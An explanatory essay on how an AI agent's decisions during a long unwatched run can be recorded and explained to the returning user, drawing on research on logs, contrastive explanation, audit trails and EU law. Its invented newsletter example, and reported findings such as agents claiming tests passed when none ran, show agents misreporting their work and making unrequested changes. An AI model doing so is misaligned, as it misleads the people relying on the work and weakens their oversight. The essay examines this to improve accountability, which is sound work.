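# Explaining an AI agent's decisions to a user who was not watching

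## The user who returns to a finished run

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools to read and write files, run commands and fetch web pages. A run is one continuous piece of work that a person delegates to an agent, such as fixing a fault in a program or surveying the research on a question. It starts with the person's instruction and ends with the agent's closing message. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily. The participants' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. Hardly anyone watches a run of that length. The returning user is the person who delegated the run, did not watch it, and now has to judge it.

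A user who returns to a finished run has two main documents to go on, the step log and the final report. The step log, also called a trace or trajectory, is the surrounding software's record of every action the agent took, in order. The final report is the agent's own account of its work, written when the run ends. In practice people mostly read the report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. Ordinarily, it found, a developer delegates a task, steps away, comes back to a message, perhaps glances at the changed files and moves on. The paper also stresses that the agent writes the report and any plan it states beforehand, while the software writes the log as the actions happen. The log can therefore be used to check both the plan and the report.

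*Making Software Meaningful* (2026) is less hopeful and describes the record of an agent's work as largely produced by the agent itself. The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because the software records that a command ran, but the agent wrote the command and any messages between commands. A log is good evidence of what the agent did but often doesn't include its reasons.

Most log entries matter only to a programmer. A decision is a point in a run where the agent took one of several available courses and the choice affected the result. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives a simple example. A rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when its sensors pick up what looks like an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. Every sensor reading is a step, but only the turn to C is a decision, and the operator asks about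 that turn afterwards. The rover can answer that there was an obstacle ahead and that it must not collide with obstacles, and it can attach a picture for the operator to check.

### What absence takes away

Suh and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher who asks an agent to find out why chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers) improves accuracy on some tests and not on others. When the researcher comes back the next morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers, generated 12 hypotheses, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models down to two and adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partially correct answers, and either choice could change the finding.

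Someone who had watched the run would know what information the agent had when it cut the list from six families to two. Perhaps the other four were too expensive to test, or perhaps the agent misread a file. Without that context, the returning researcher may mistake a sensible choice for an odd one, or the reverse. The output may not reveal that anything was rejected, since a table of results for two families looks complete to a reader who never knew there were six. The researcher has also missed the chance to object before the experiments ran. A short message such as "Keep all six" would have been enough while the agent was choosing, but the same change the next day requires a new set of experiments.

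A user who returns to a finished run can also be unsure which actions they authorized, which they would know if they had been present. *Making Software Meaningful* raises the question of whether an agent sent an email because the user endorsed sending it or because the agent inferred the wish from indirect evidence.

A user who returns to a finished run can still accept the work, correct it by hand, undo it, redirect the agent with a new instruction, or delegate differently next time. Undoing is not always possible. Of the 355,942 actions in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 (0.3 percent) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Such commands are rare, but a user deciding whether to accept or undo the work needs to know whether the run contained one.

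Choosing also takes time. Most people interviewed for *Atlas* said that making sense of a run took one to two hours or more. One needed 30 minutes to an hour to understand the output of runs that took only 5 to 30 minutes. Asking the agent for a summary is of limited help. Suh and colleagues argue that follow-up questions suit a user who already knows what to look for, whereas a returning user often has to discover which choices to ask about.

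### Single predictions and live monitoring

Much of the research on explaining AI systems developed to explain single outputs. When a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, a technique called feature attribution scores each input (income, age of the account, missed payments) by how far it pushed the model toward refusal. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) shows that feature attribution can identify which inputs influenced one action in a series, but not how the action served the agent's longer aim or how the agent expected to handle the consequences. In a series, earlier choices also limit later ones. The agent may change its plan partway or meet an event that its model of the world did not include, and either one needs its own explanation.

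Baier and colleagues divide what can be explained into the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced them, and the environment in which the agent acted. A returning user mostly wants the sequence, with enough about the environment to make sense of it (an import failed, a website was down). The algorithm's inner workings are more useful to engineers. It is less clear how well the methods in Baier and colleagues' overview apply to the agents that people now leave running overnight. Many of the methods assume a planner with an explicit model of its task or a learner with an explicit reward, while these agents typically start from a written instruction and a set of tools.

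Some interfaces let a user who is watching an agent plan with it, approve its actions or redirect it as it works. This user needs to notice trouble early and be able to interrupt. Each update can be brief because the user saw the one before it. A user who returns after the run can no longer steer it, and comes all at once to a series of decisions that built on one another, without having seen any of them. Giving this user the live feed amounts to giving them the log. Existing tools for reading logs do not quite meet this user's needs either, since according to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) they mainly serve developers, for debugging, monitoring and failure analysis.

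### Earlier work on explaining after the fact

The problem is older than language models. The US Army has long trained with after-action reviews. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, quotes the Army's definition of them as reviews that let soldiers, leaders and units discover for themselves what happened in an exercise and why. Participants in a live exercise can answer questions, but once computer-controlled soldiers and pilots took over some of the roles, nobody could question them.

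*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. After a mission, Debrief produced a summary, and the user could select a statement in it, such as one saying that the pilot had started using its weapons, and ask why. Debrief then recalled the situation at that moment and reran the decision, removing features of the situation one at a time to find which ones changed the choice. It gave those features as the answer. Explaining the decision to use weapons took seven reruns. Debrief also listed an action the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances, which was to fly toward the enemy aircraft and close the distance.

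Ten years later, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described the review phase of Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which the player commands about 120 simulated soldiers. A mission lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and left a log of thousands or tens of thousands of events. The system marked nine kinds of key event on a timeline, including deaths, wounds, first contact with the enemy, and the start and end of a platoon's task. The player could stop the replay, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about that soldier's platoon. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), who include van Lent, credit this work in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence".

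The explanation system in Full Spectrum Command could report that a platoon would secure a building's perimeter and then assault it, but it could not explain why the perimeter came first, because it stored the order of the steps without the reason for it. The developers also removed explanations of what smaller units did, because they wanted the player to concentrate on the platoons and because the explanations had exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Removing these explanations may be tolerable in a training game, but it would defeat the purpose of an account of delegated work. An Army evaluation of the game in 2003 did not report on the explanations, so it is unknown whether they helped anyone.

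Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, have since adapted the military procedure for people who assess an AI agent. They argue that without a set process, two people may judge the same agent differently only because they used different methods. The parallel with the returning user is limited because the player in Full Spectrum Command wrote the plan and was on the simulated battlefield, though sometimes far from the action. The review filled gaps in what the player had experienced, whereas a returning user has only the instruction they gave.

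A closer case is the mobile robot in *Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016), which escorted visitors and carried objects between rooms in an office building. Nobody could tell its route by looking at it when it arrived, and an office worker might want to know why it was late. A program described the route in English, at its simplest as a series of distances and turns, and could vary the wording and detail for different listeners. But it worked from the robot's route plan and did not distinguish a route still to come from one already travelled, so its description could be accurate about the corridors and still leave out the delay.

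Suchman (1985) had warned of something like this in general terms. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions*, which became a well-known book, argued that people act largely by responding to circumstances as they meet them, and that a plan reconstructed afterwards leaves out the improvisation and makes the action seem to have followed the plan. Her opening example is the navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, who steers by wind, waves and stars and can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course.

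Agents that write down a plan, act, and then write a report make it possible to test the claim with numbers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R of each session to sequences of action types (read, write, execute and so on). They then calculated

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

where LCS is the length of the longest series of items that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report's sequence. If a report implies four actions, and the plan contains three of them in order but the log only two, the index is 0.25. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what happened.

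Across 2,327 sessions the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. They did when the agent had departed from it, and the index rose with the distance between plan and execution (rank correlation 0.55). The index is coarse, because a typical report contained only four claims, and it does not measure intent. Every session also involved coding. Still, the results support Suchman where the agent changed course, which is when a returning user most needs the report.

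### The newsletter run

The following example is invented, numbers included.

A user publishes a newsletter with 13,000 subscribers and wants to change mail providers. In the evening the user tells an agent to move the subscribers to the new provider, and goes to bed. The agent takes 212 steps: 131 reads, 38 writes, 29 commands and 14 network calls. (The median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection had 59 actions.)

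During the night the agent makes four decisions that affect the result:

- It classes 1,840 addresses as inactive and leaves them out of the file for the new provider.
- It drops the "region" column from the file after two failed imports.
- It skips the test mailing.
- It keeps the account with the old provider open.

The new provider's system imports 11,160 addresses. The agent then checks the imported rows only against the file it uploaded, from which it had already removed the 1,840. Its final report reads, "All subscribers have been moved and the import was verified."

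"All subscribers" is wrong because 1,840 people, about one in seven, were missing. "Verified" is harder to fault because the agent did make a comparison, whereas in some of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, an agent declared that all tests had passed when it had run none. But comparing against the filtered file can only catch addresses lost between that file and the new provider, so the check would have given the same result even if the agent had filtered out half the list.

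The final report leaves out several things the returning user would need to know. The agent classed 1,840 people as inactive, so they will not get the next issue. The user would need to know what rule it used, since they may know of readers whose opens a provider can't count. The agent also dropped the region data to get past a failed import, which the user might have fixed another way. If they send different editions to different regions, the missing data will matter by the next issue. Nobody has yet sent a message through the new provider, though the user could still fix that in a few minutes with a test mailing. The old account is still open and is the obvious place to recover the missing addresses and region data, but a user who believes that all subscribers have moved has good reason to close it.

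## What a returning user needs to find out

The user in the newsletter example would probably first ask whether every subscriber had moved. On learning that 1,840 had not, they would ask which ones, what rule the agent had used, and whether they could still add them. An account is useful if it answers questions like these, but most of them only occur to someone who already knows about the 1,840 addresses.

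### What researchers struggled to recover

The interviews for *Atlas* are the closest available evidence on what returning users look for. Suh and colleagues interviewed twelve people in fields from machine learning to economics and neuroscience, for 40 to 70 minutes each. They sorted the participants' difficulties into linking the work to its goal, recovering what the agent had decided and why, and making sense of the outputs.

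Even researchers who had written a plan found it hard to tell how the agent's decisions related to their goal. A plan set the task but left open which hypotheses to try first or how to resolve an ambiguity, so the researcher had to work out afterwards whether the agent's choices had served the original question. One participant kept the research objectives in a file and told the agent to consult it at every review. Another built a system for checking each task against the specification it came from. In the newsletter run, the dropped addresses matter because the user presumably wants every reader to get the next issue.

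All twelve participants had trouble reconstructing decisions. One discovered by accident that an agent had set an experiment's sample limit to 20 instead of 2,000. In another case, a wrong if-statement invalidated an experiment, and the researcher caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A research engineer confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found an implementation error that had affected the result. Agents also made larger choices silently, such as discarding promising hypotheses without giving a reason.

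An account that covered only changes of strategy would have left out the sample limit. Checking the run against the plan would not have been enough for the research engineer either. The interviews can't show how common such errors are, because people could describe only the ones they had noticed.

Every participant also reported that the volume of output often or always overwhelmed them. One neuroscientist could not see the pattern by reading the reports one at a time, so they built a table by hand, with brain areas as rows, phases of the experimental task as columns and the verdict on each hypothesis in the cells. This difficulty may be specific to research. The newsletter run produced one imported list, and Suh and colleagues expect that in more procedural work, checking requirements and finding exceptions may matter more than viewing the outputs in several ways.

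In interviews by Suh and colleagues, every participant described delegating more work to an agent when they could see that its decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they could not. When one participant's agent set out the options with its reasons, the participant followed its top recommendation 80 percent of the time. Another became less willing to delegate long tasks after being caught out by hidden choices. These are self-reports, and delegating more is an improvement only if the agent's work deserves it. A smooth but incomplete account of the agent's decisions might also lead people to delegate more. Still, the interviews alone make a fair case for reporting an agent's decisions to users, and Suh and colleagues went on to build and test an interface that displays them.

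### "Why this rather than that?"

People rarely want every cause of an event. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to each other. Its best-known conclusion is that explanations are contrastive, meaning they answer the question "why this rather than that?", where "that" is the option the asker had in mind. Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil.

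The same fact needs different explanations depending on the foil, which is the alternative the person asking has in mind. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot was a reason to do that too.

The excluded newsletter addresses are a similar case. Suppose the agent explains that mailing inactive addresses can cause messages to land in spam folders. That might explain why it did not add all 13,000 people to the active mailing list. But a user who wanted to keep the 1,840 excluded contacts would still not know why the agent left them out altogether instead of importing them under a separate label and not mailing them, which would have protected delivery equally well.

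Contrast can also make an answer shorter. Miller uses the example of a program that identifies insects and spiders from pictures. Six legs are enough to explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", although not every animal with six legs is a beetle. The explainer only has to find a difference between the two cases, and doesn't need to know every cause.

Miller also concludes that people select one or two causes from a long chain and find causes more satisfying than statistics. A returning user would learn more from the rule the agent used to call an address inactive than from an estimate that most such addresses are dormant. People also fit explanations to what they think the listener already believes. Miller therefore distinguishes explaining a decision from displaying the chain of causes behind it, which a layperson may be unable to interpret. By that standard, giving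 the user the step log does not explain the run.

Miller suggests that persuasion could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads someone to act in a positive way. This is poor advice for explaining delegated work, because the returning user is reading to decide whether to accept the work, and an explanation chosen because it convinces them would defeat that purpose.

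### Beliefs, desires and valuings

An explainer who knows the contrast must still choose what kind of reason to give. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, draws on the work of the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their own behaviour by giving desires (what they wanted), beliefs (what they thought was true) and valuings (what they liked or disliked about an action or its outcome). The paper applies these ideas to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that explicitly store their beliefs, goals and available plans.

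Their example is Jo, an academic who wants coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen has bad free coffee, but the machine needs a staff card. His colleague Ann has good free coffee in her office, if she is there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. The program represents the options as a tree, with the goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below, and individual actions at the bottom. To explain why Jo went to the shop, it goes to the point where the options part and collects

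- the condition that made the chosen option possible (he had money);
- the conditions that ruled other options out (Ann was not in her office);
- the preference that decided between the options still available (he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's).

The explanation can also include the goal, the later action that a step prepared for, and any option Jo tried without success. For example, if Ann had left for a meeting by the time Jo reached her office, the explanation would include his failed attempt to get coffee there.

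The dropped "region" column fits this pattern. The agent believed the import would keep failing with the column in place, its goal was to complete the import, and it preferred a completed import without regions to an unfinished one with them. The user could accept the belief and the goal but reject the preference, because they need the regions to send the right edition. An explanation that left out this valuing would hide the part of the decision the user is best placed to judge.

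Survey participants also liked explanations that contained valuings. In the first of two studies by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people ranked five explanations of Jo's behaviour. They preferred explanations that combined valuings with beliefs, or made a specific comparison such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than the shop", over explanations that gave only beliefs or a goal with beliefs.

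The second study, Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (2023), used a situation closer to that of a returning user. It asked people to imagine that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home without being asked, although they usually walked or cycled. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by about 11, a belief by about 2.3, and a desire by about 1.7. Mentioning that the ticket was needed to catch the bus lowered the odds, but only the longest explanation mentioned this, and its length may have put people off. The favourite explanation combined valuings and beliefs and was not the shortest, which counts against the earlier practice of giving a single reason.

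Both studies measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps them spot a bad decision. The method also requires an explicit tree of goals and preferences, which an agent built on a language model usually lacks. That agent's stated preferences therefore need checking in a way that Jo's do not.

### Adding the alternative

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) combined the two approaches so that a BDI agent could answer "why did you do X instead of F?". The method uses F, the foil, to filter the full explanation. It finds the point in the tree where the routes to X and F diverge, then removes the goals and conditions that both routes share, along with the conditions for actions before X.

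Suppose Jo gets his own staff card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. The full explanation of why he got his own card has six parts: he wanted kitchen coffee, he had his own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, he preferred his own card to a borrowed one, and he preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why he got his own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the explanation needs only two of these parts, that he had his own card and that he preferred using it.

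Winikoff compared the lengths of contrastive and full explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant while the full ones kept growing. This is encouraging for long runs, provided that someone names the foil (the alternative that the decision is compared with).

If nobody does, the method pools the explanations for every valid foil:

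E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), for all f in V(X)

E(X/f) is the set of reasons for doing X instead of f, and V(X) is the set of actions that could have replaced X. In the coffee example, V(X) contains borrowing a card, setting off for Ann's office and setting off for the shop. Combining the reasons for all three gives the full six-part explanation again, so the explanation ends up no shorter.

Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations (why the system did one thing rather than another) and no explanation, using three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Of 161 responses, 104 were usable. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. They trusted both systems more with a contrastive explanation than with a full one, but neither kind produced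 significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

Winikoff suspects that full explanations were too long or complex. He also suggests that some of the mixed preferences may be due to a mismatched foil, where the explanation contrasts the robot's action with an alternative the participant did not have in mind. In one scenario, the explanation contrasted flipping a pancake with a spatula against throwing it. A participant who had never considered throwing it might have wanted to know why the robot flipped it at that moment, but the filter had removed the fact that the pancake was ready. Winikoff advises making sure that the foil matches the user's expectation, for example by having the user state it.

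### When the user has no alternative in mind

A returning user often can't follow that advice. The researcher in the *Atlas* interviews had to discover that the number was 20 before asking "why 20 rather than 2,000?" The newsletter's owner believes that all subscribers have moved, so has no reason to ask why 1,840 did not.

Other systems also rely on the user already knowing something about the run. In *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari), the question already includes an event and an alternative to it, and the program searches the record of the run for the explanation. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) has a person and an agent reveal their versions of events to each other bit by bit until they find where the versions diverge. This would suit someone who had watched the run and misunderstood part of it, but a returning user has no version of the night's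 events to compare.

One of the shortcuts in Winikoff's filter is also less reliable when the user was absent. He assumes that a person who asks about an action found it the earliest unexpected one, and so accepts what came before. That is reasonable for someone who saw the earlier actions. But if the newsletter's owner asks why the agent skipped the test mailing, we can't infer that they accept the removal of 1,840 addresses several hours earlier, because they may not know about it.

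It is better for the account to supply the fact and the foil together, even if the user isn't asking a contrastive question. Miller reports the view of the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that some why-questions have no foil and call for an unbroken chain of causes instead. People usually ask these out of curiosity, whereas they ask contrastive questions when something has surprised them. "What happened last night?" sounds more like curiosity. But an unbroken chain for a run of 212 steps would be close to the log itself, and the user needs to find the few places where they would have wanted something else.

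The user's instruction is the best place to look for a foil. The newsletter's owner asked the agent to move the subscribers, so the agent should report that it moved 11,160 of the 13,000 and left out 1,840 that it classed as inactive. The owner then learns about the omission without having to suspect it first. And because the user wrote the instruction before the run, the agent could not have chosen it to make its own work look good.

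When the instruction doesn't cover something, the agent's actions can be compared with ordinary practice. The owner never mentioned a test mailing, but people commonly send one before using a new mail provider, so its absence is worth reporting. The agent's actions can also be compared with the user's own habits. In the phone-assistant study, the bus ticket surprised people because in the scenario they usually walked or cycled.

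It also helps to tell the user which other options the agent tried or considered, especially after a failure. "The agent dropped the region column after two failed imports" leaves the user to guess what else was possible. If the log shows that the agent also considered importing the regions separately, the account should include that option and why the agent rejected it, but it should not include options that the log doesn't show. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement that fact and foil (what happened and the alternative it is compared with) have a largely similar history, which helps exclude useless comparisons. For example, choosing a different mail provider would have avoided the import error, but it was not a real alternative when the import failed.

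Whoever writes the account can influence how the reader judges a decision by choosing the foil, the alternative it is compared with. Almost any decision looks sensible beside a sufficiently bad alternative. For example, dropping one column seems prudent compared with abandoning the whole move. An account is harder to slant if it compares each decision with the instruction first and with other options afterwards.

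### Readers other than the user

People other than the returning user may also need to know what an agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that different readers need different evidence and that one record rarely serves them all without translation. The newsletter run shows how much their needs differ.

| Reader | What they have to settle | What they need from the newsletter run |
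|---|---|---|
| Returning user | Whether to accept, correct or undo the work | The four decisions, the missing addresses and region data, and the fact that the old account is still open |
| Developer of the agent | Why the agent behaved as it did and how to fix it | The error messages from the failed imports, the file at each attempt, and the code of the final comparison |
| Auditor | Whether the agent stayed within its authority | The instruction, the agent's permissions on both mail accounts, any rules in force, and a preserved record of each decision |
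| Dropped subscriber | What happened to them and how to reverse it | That they are off the list, who is responsible, and how to get back on |

A developer's record can contain too much for other readers. Giving a dropped subscriber the full log, for instance, would reveal other people's addresses. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for separate readers, each tied to the same identifier for the action, so that no explanation can diverge from the underlying record. They also include operators among the readers, who oversee running agents and need current warnings more than a history.

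Designers most easily forget the outsider who is affected by an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which functions each made clearly visible. Forty clearly showed the tools the agent acted through, and 37 showed how its actions were monitored or recorded. Only two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and only one, a general design proposal rather than a description of a working agent, showed a way for someone to contest an action. One person did the main coding, and the count covers only what the documents disclosed. Some of the systems may therefore have had appeal procedures that nobody wrote about, though outsiders could hardly use procedures they had no way of finding.

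The dropped subscribers have an even more basic problem, because they will notice only that the newsletter has stopped coming. They don't know that an agent was involved and have no log to ask for. In practice, they depend on the newsletter's owner to find the omission, so the agent's explanation to the owner affects them too, even though they will never read it.

### Legal rights to an explanation

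European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. For example, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitled a customer in Austria to "meaningful information about the logic involved" after a mobile phone company refused her a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in February 2025.

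The Court held that the customer could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

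An agent's step log with several hundred entries would seem to fail the same test, although the ruling did not concern such logs. The Court's suggestion about different data is close to what the research on contrast recommends, but it addresses what would have changed the outcome rather than why one outcome occurred instead of another.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the Act's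 high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so whether its own start date has moved is debatable, but it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

Neither right would be likely to help someone dropped from a newsletter list, since both apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. They could matter a great deal if the overnight task were sorting job applications. The employer would then have to provide the explanation, and the employee who delegated the sorting might have to give a rejected applicant reasons for a decision the employee did not see the agent make.

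## From a step log to a list of decisions

Before anyone can explain an agent's decision to a returning user or a rejected job applicant, they have to know that the agent made one. The evidence is in the step log, but the log has one entry per action, and a decision may span twenty entries, take up one line within an entry, or have no entry.

### What a log holds and what it lacks

These are six of the 212 entries from the newsletter run, with details as invented as the rest of the example.

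| Step | Time | Action | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 22:48 | Write | Script for cleaning the list | Saved |
| 59 | 22:49 | Command | Run the script | 13,000 rows in, 11,160 rows out |
| 141 | 01:52 | Network call | Import at the new provider | Failed: error in column "region" |
| 149 | 02:05 | Network call | Import at the new provider | Failed: error in column "region" |
| 156 | 02:19 | Write | Upload file without "region" | Saved |
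| 158 | 02:21 | Network call | Import at the new provider | 11,160 rows accepted |

A programmer who opened the script would find that it removes every address with no recorded open in the past 12 months. But the entries don't show why the agent chose 12 months over 24, or whether it considered importing those addresses under a separate label. They also omit the assumption behind the rule, that people whose opens the old provider didn't record weren't reading the emails.

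Real logs can hold less than this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but neither the query nor the data that came back. An auditor can see that the call happened but can't reconstruct it. In another example, the log shows that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the rewritten one. Without those entries, nobody reading the log can tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get around the check.

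Nian and colleagues find that current logs rarely mark retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct phases of a run. This makes decisions harder to find, because agents often make them just after something fails, as the newsletter agent did with the region column.

A longer log does not make up for a missing field. If the user told the agent to ask before removing anyone, but the log has no field for approvals, it can't show whether the agent obeyed. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this point, and treat "undecidable" as a third possible verdict beside "complied" and "violated". Similarly, if no entry records the agent's reason for a decision, a reader can only guess at it.

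### What to record during the run

A designer who wants a good account afterwards therefore has to arrange for more than a list of actions. The most useful addition is a decision record, a short entry added to the log when the agent commits to a course. For the excluded addresses, it might contain:

- the choice (leave out addresses with no recorded open in 12 months);
- the alternatives (import everyone, or import the quiet addresses under a separate label and not mail them);
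- the reason (mail to dormant addresses can push later issues into spam folders);
- the assumption (recorded opens show who reads the newsletter);
- the steps the agent relied on, and the files the choice affected.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes a similar proposal for whole organisations. It recommends that companies log approvals and waivers, with their rationale and scope, beside the technical data. At present these are often kept in email threads. The framework covers choices such as approving a model for release, not those an agent makes while no one is watching, but a reviewer needs much the same information about both.

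The log also needs provenance links, which connect each output to the actions and inputs that produced it. The new provider's list came from an upload file, the file came from the cleaning script, and the script read an export from the old provider. With these links, a user who notices that one reader is missing can trace the loss back to step 59. As Nian and colleagues point out, a log normally records what each step did but not what it relied on. Without the links, somebody has to infer those dependencies.

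The order of steps in a log doesn't reliably show which steps depended on which. The agent dropped the region column at step 156 because of errors at steps 141 and 149, with other work in between. Software can record some dependencies automatically by tracking which files each command reads and writes. It can't as easily detect that an error message led the agent to change its plan, so the agent has to report that.

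Finally, the record needs protection against alteration, since an agent with permission to edit files might be able to edit its own log. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint (a hash) calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and anyone who recalculates the hashes can find the mismatch.

Nian and colleagues rank hash chains above logs that only forbid deletion and below digitally signed logs, which an outsider can verify without relying on the original system. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate, the newsletter run would have taken less than two seconds longer, so the delay is a weak reason to leave the protection out. However, a hash chain can't show whether a recorded reason was true.

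Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Ojewale and colleagues describe the purpose as letting regulators verify that a system operated as intended and met its obligations. This is one of the high-risk duties that were postponed, and it now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. An agent that moves a mailing list would almost certainly fall outside the duty. Because the duty concerns events, a log that contains no reasons might well comply.

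### Who picks out the decisions

The simplest method is to tell the agent to write a decision record whenever it chooses between courses of action. The agent knows its options at that moment, so it can list alternatives that would otherwise go unrecorded. But it has to recognise that it is making a decision. The agent in the *Atlas* interviews that set a sample limit of 20 instead of 2,000 may have treated the number as a routine setting. If so, it would not have recorded the limit even if it had been told to record its decisions. A stricter instruction to record every choice would make the sample limit hard to find among entries about file names and formatting.

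Another method is to review the log at intervals. Zheng's *Make the agent show its work* describes a prototype that prompts the agent after every few events to judge whether it has just made a decision. If it has, the interface collapses those events into one entry. In a demonstration with a wine-recommending agent, eight events became "Chose a Côtes du Rhône over Malbec or Chianti", which the user could click to ask why.

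In a companion write-up, *Experiments on agent decision observability*, Zheng says the method takes one extra model call about every six events, which would mean about 35 calls for the newsletter run. Zheng had not yet tried it on logs of more than 1,000 records. The failed imports and the dropped column span 16 steps, so a model given only six steps at a time might find an error in one window and an unexplained edit in another.

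A second model, rather than the agent, could review the log afterward. It would read the log without the agent's assumptions, but also without access to anything the agent had considered and not written down.

Zheng's interface tags each decision as stated, meaning the agent put it into words itself, or inferred, meaning somebody reconstructed it from the agent's actions. The distinction is useful, but one tag per decision is too coarse. In the newsletter run, the script proves that the agent excluded people with no recorded opens. If the agent wrote nothing about its motive, "to protect delivery" is only a plausible guess. A single "inferred" tag would make the exclusion look as doubtful as the motive. Tagging the choice, the alternatives and the reason separately avoids this. Even then, a "stated" tag on a reason shows only that the agent wrote it, not that the reason drove the choice.

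The prototype also attaches a confidence score to each decision, such as 0.84. Zheng reports no test of how often decisions with that score are right, so a user should not read it as the probability that the decision is right.

People can also look for decisions before the agent runs. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, Yocco has designers and engineers draw an agent's whole workflow and mark each point where it stops following fixed rules and makes an estimate. An insurer that did this found three such points in its claims agent: assessing photographs of the damage, checking the police report for liability questions, and matching the claim to the customer's policy. The agent's software logged more than 50 events per claim, most of no interest to a customer.

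This works well for an agent that does the same job every time, but an agent that plans its own work has no workflow to draw in advance. Looking for estimates can also mislead. The newsletter script estimated nothing, since it applied a fixed rule to every address. The agent had made its decision earlier, when it wrote that rule.

Yocco also has people watch an agent and say so whenever they wonder why it did something. A returning user missed the run, but a designer could replay old runs for other people and learn which kinds of decisions make them ask why.

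### Scoring importance

Any of these methods may produce dozens of decisions, and someone then has to rank them. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, offers a precise measure. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score the importance of a state s, meaning a situation that the agent meets, as

I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. The importance of a state is the gap in expected reward between its best and worst available actions.

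Their example is a self-driving car. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, whereas two turns in a city may lead to nearly the same arrival time. Suppose each minute of driving subtracts one point. If 10 minutes remain after taking the exit and 35 after missing it, the importance of the decision is 25. If 10 minutes remain after one city turn and 11 after the other, the importance is 1.

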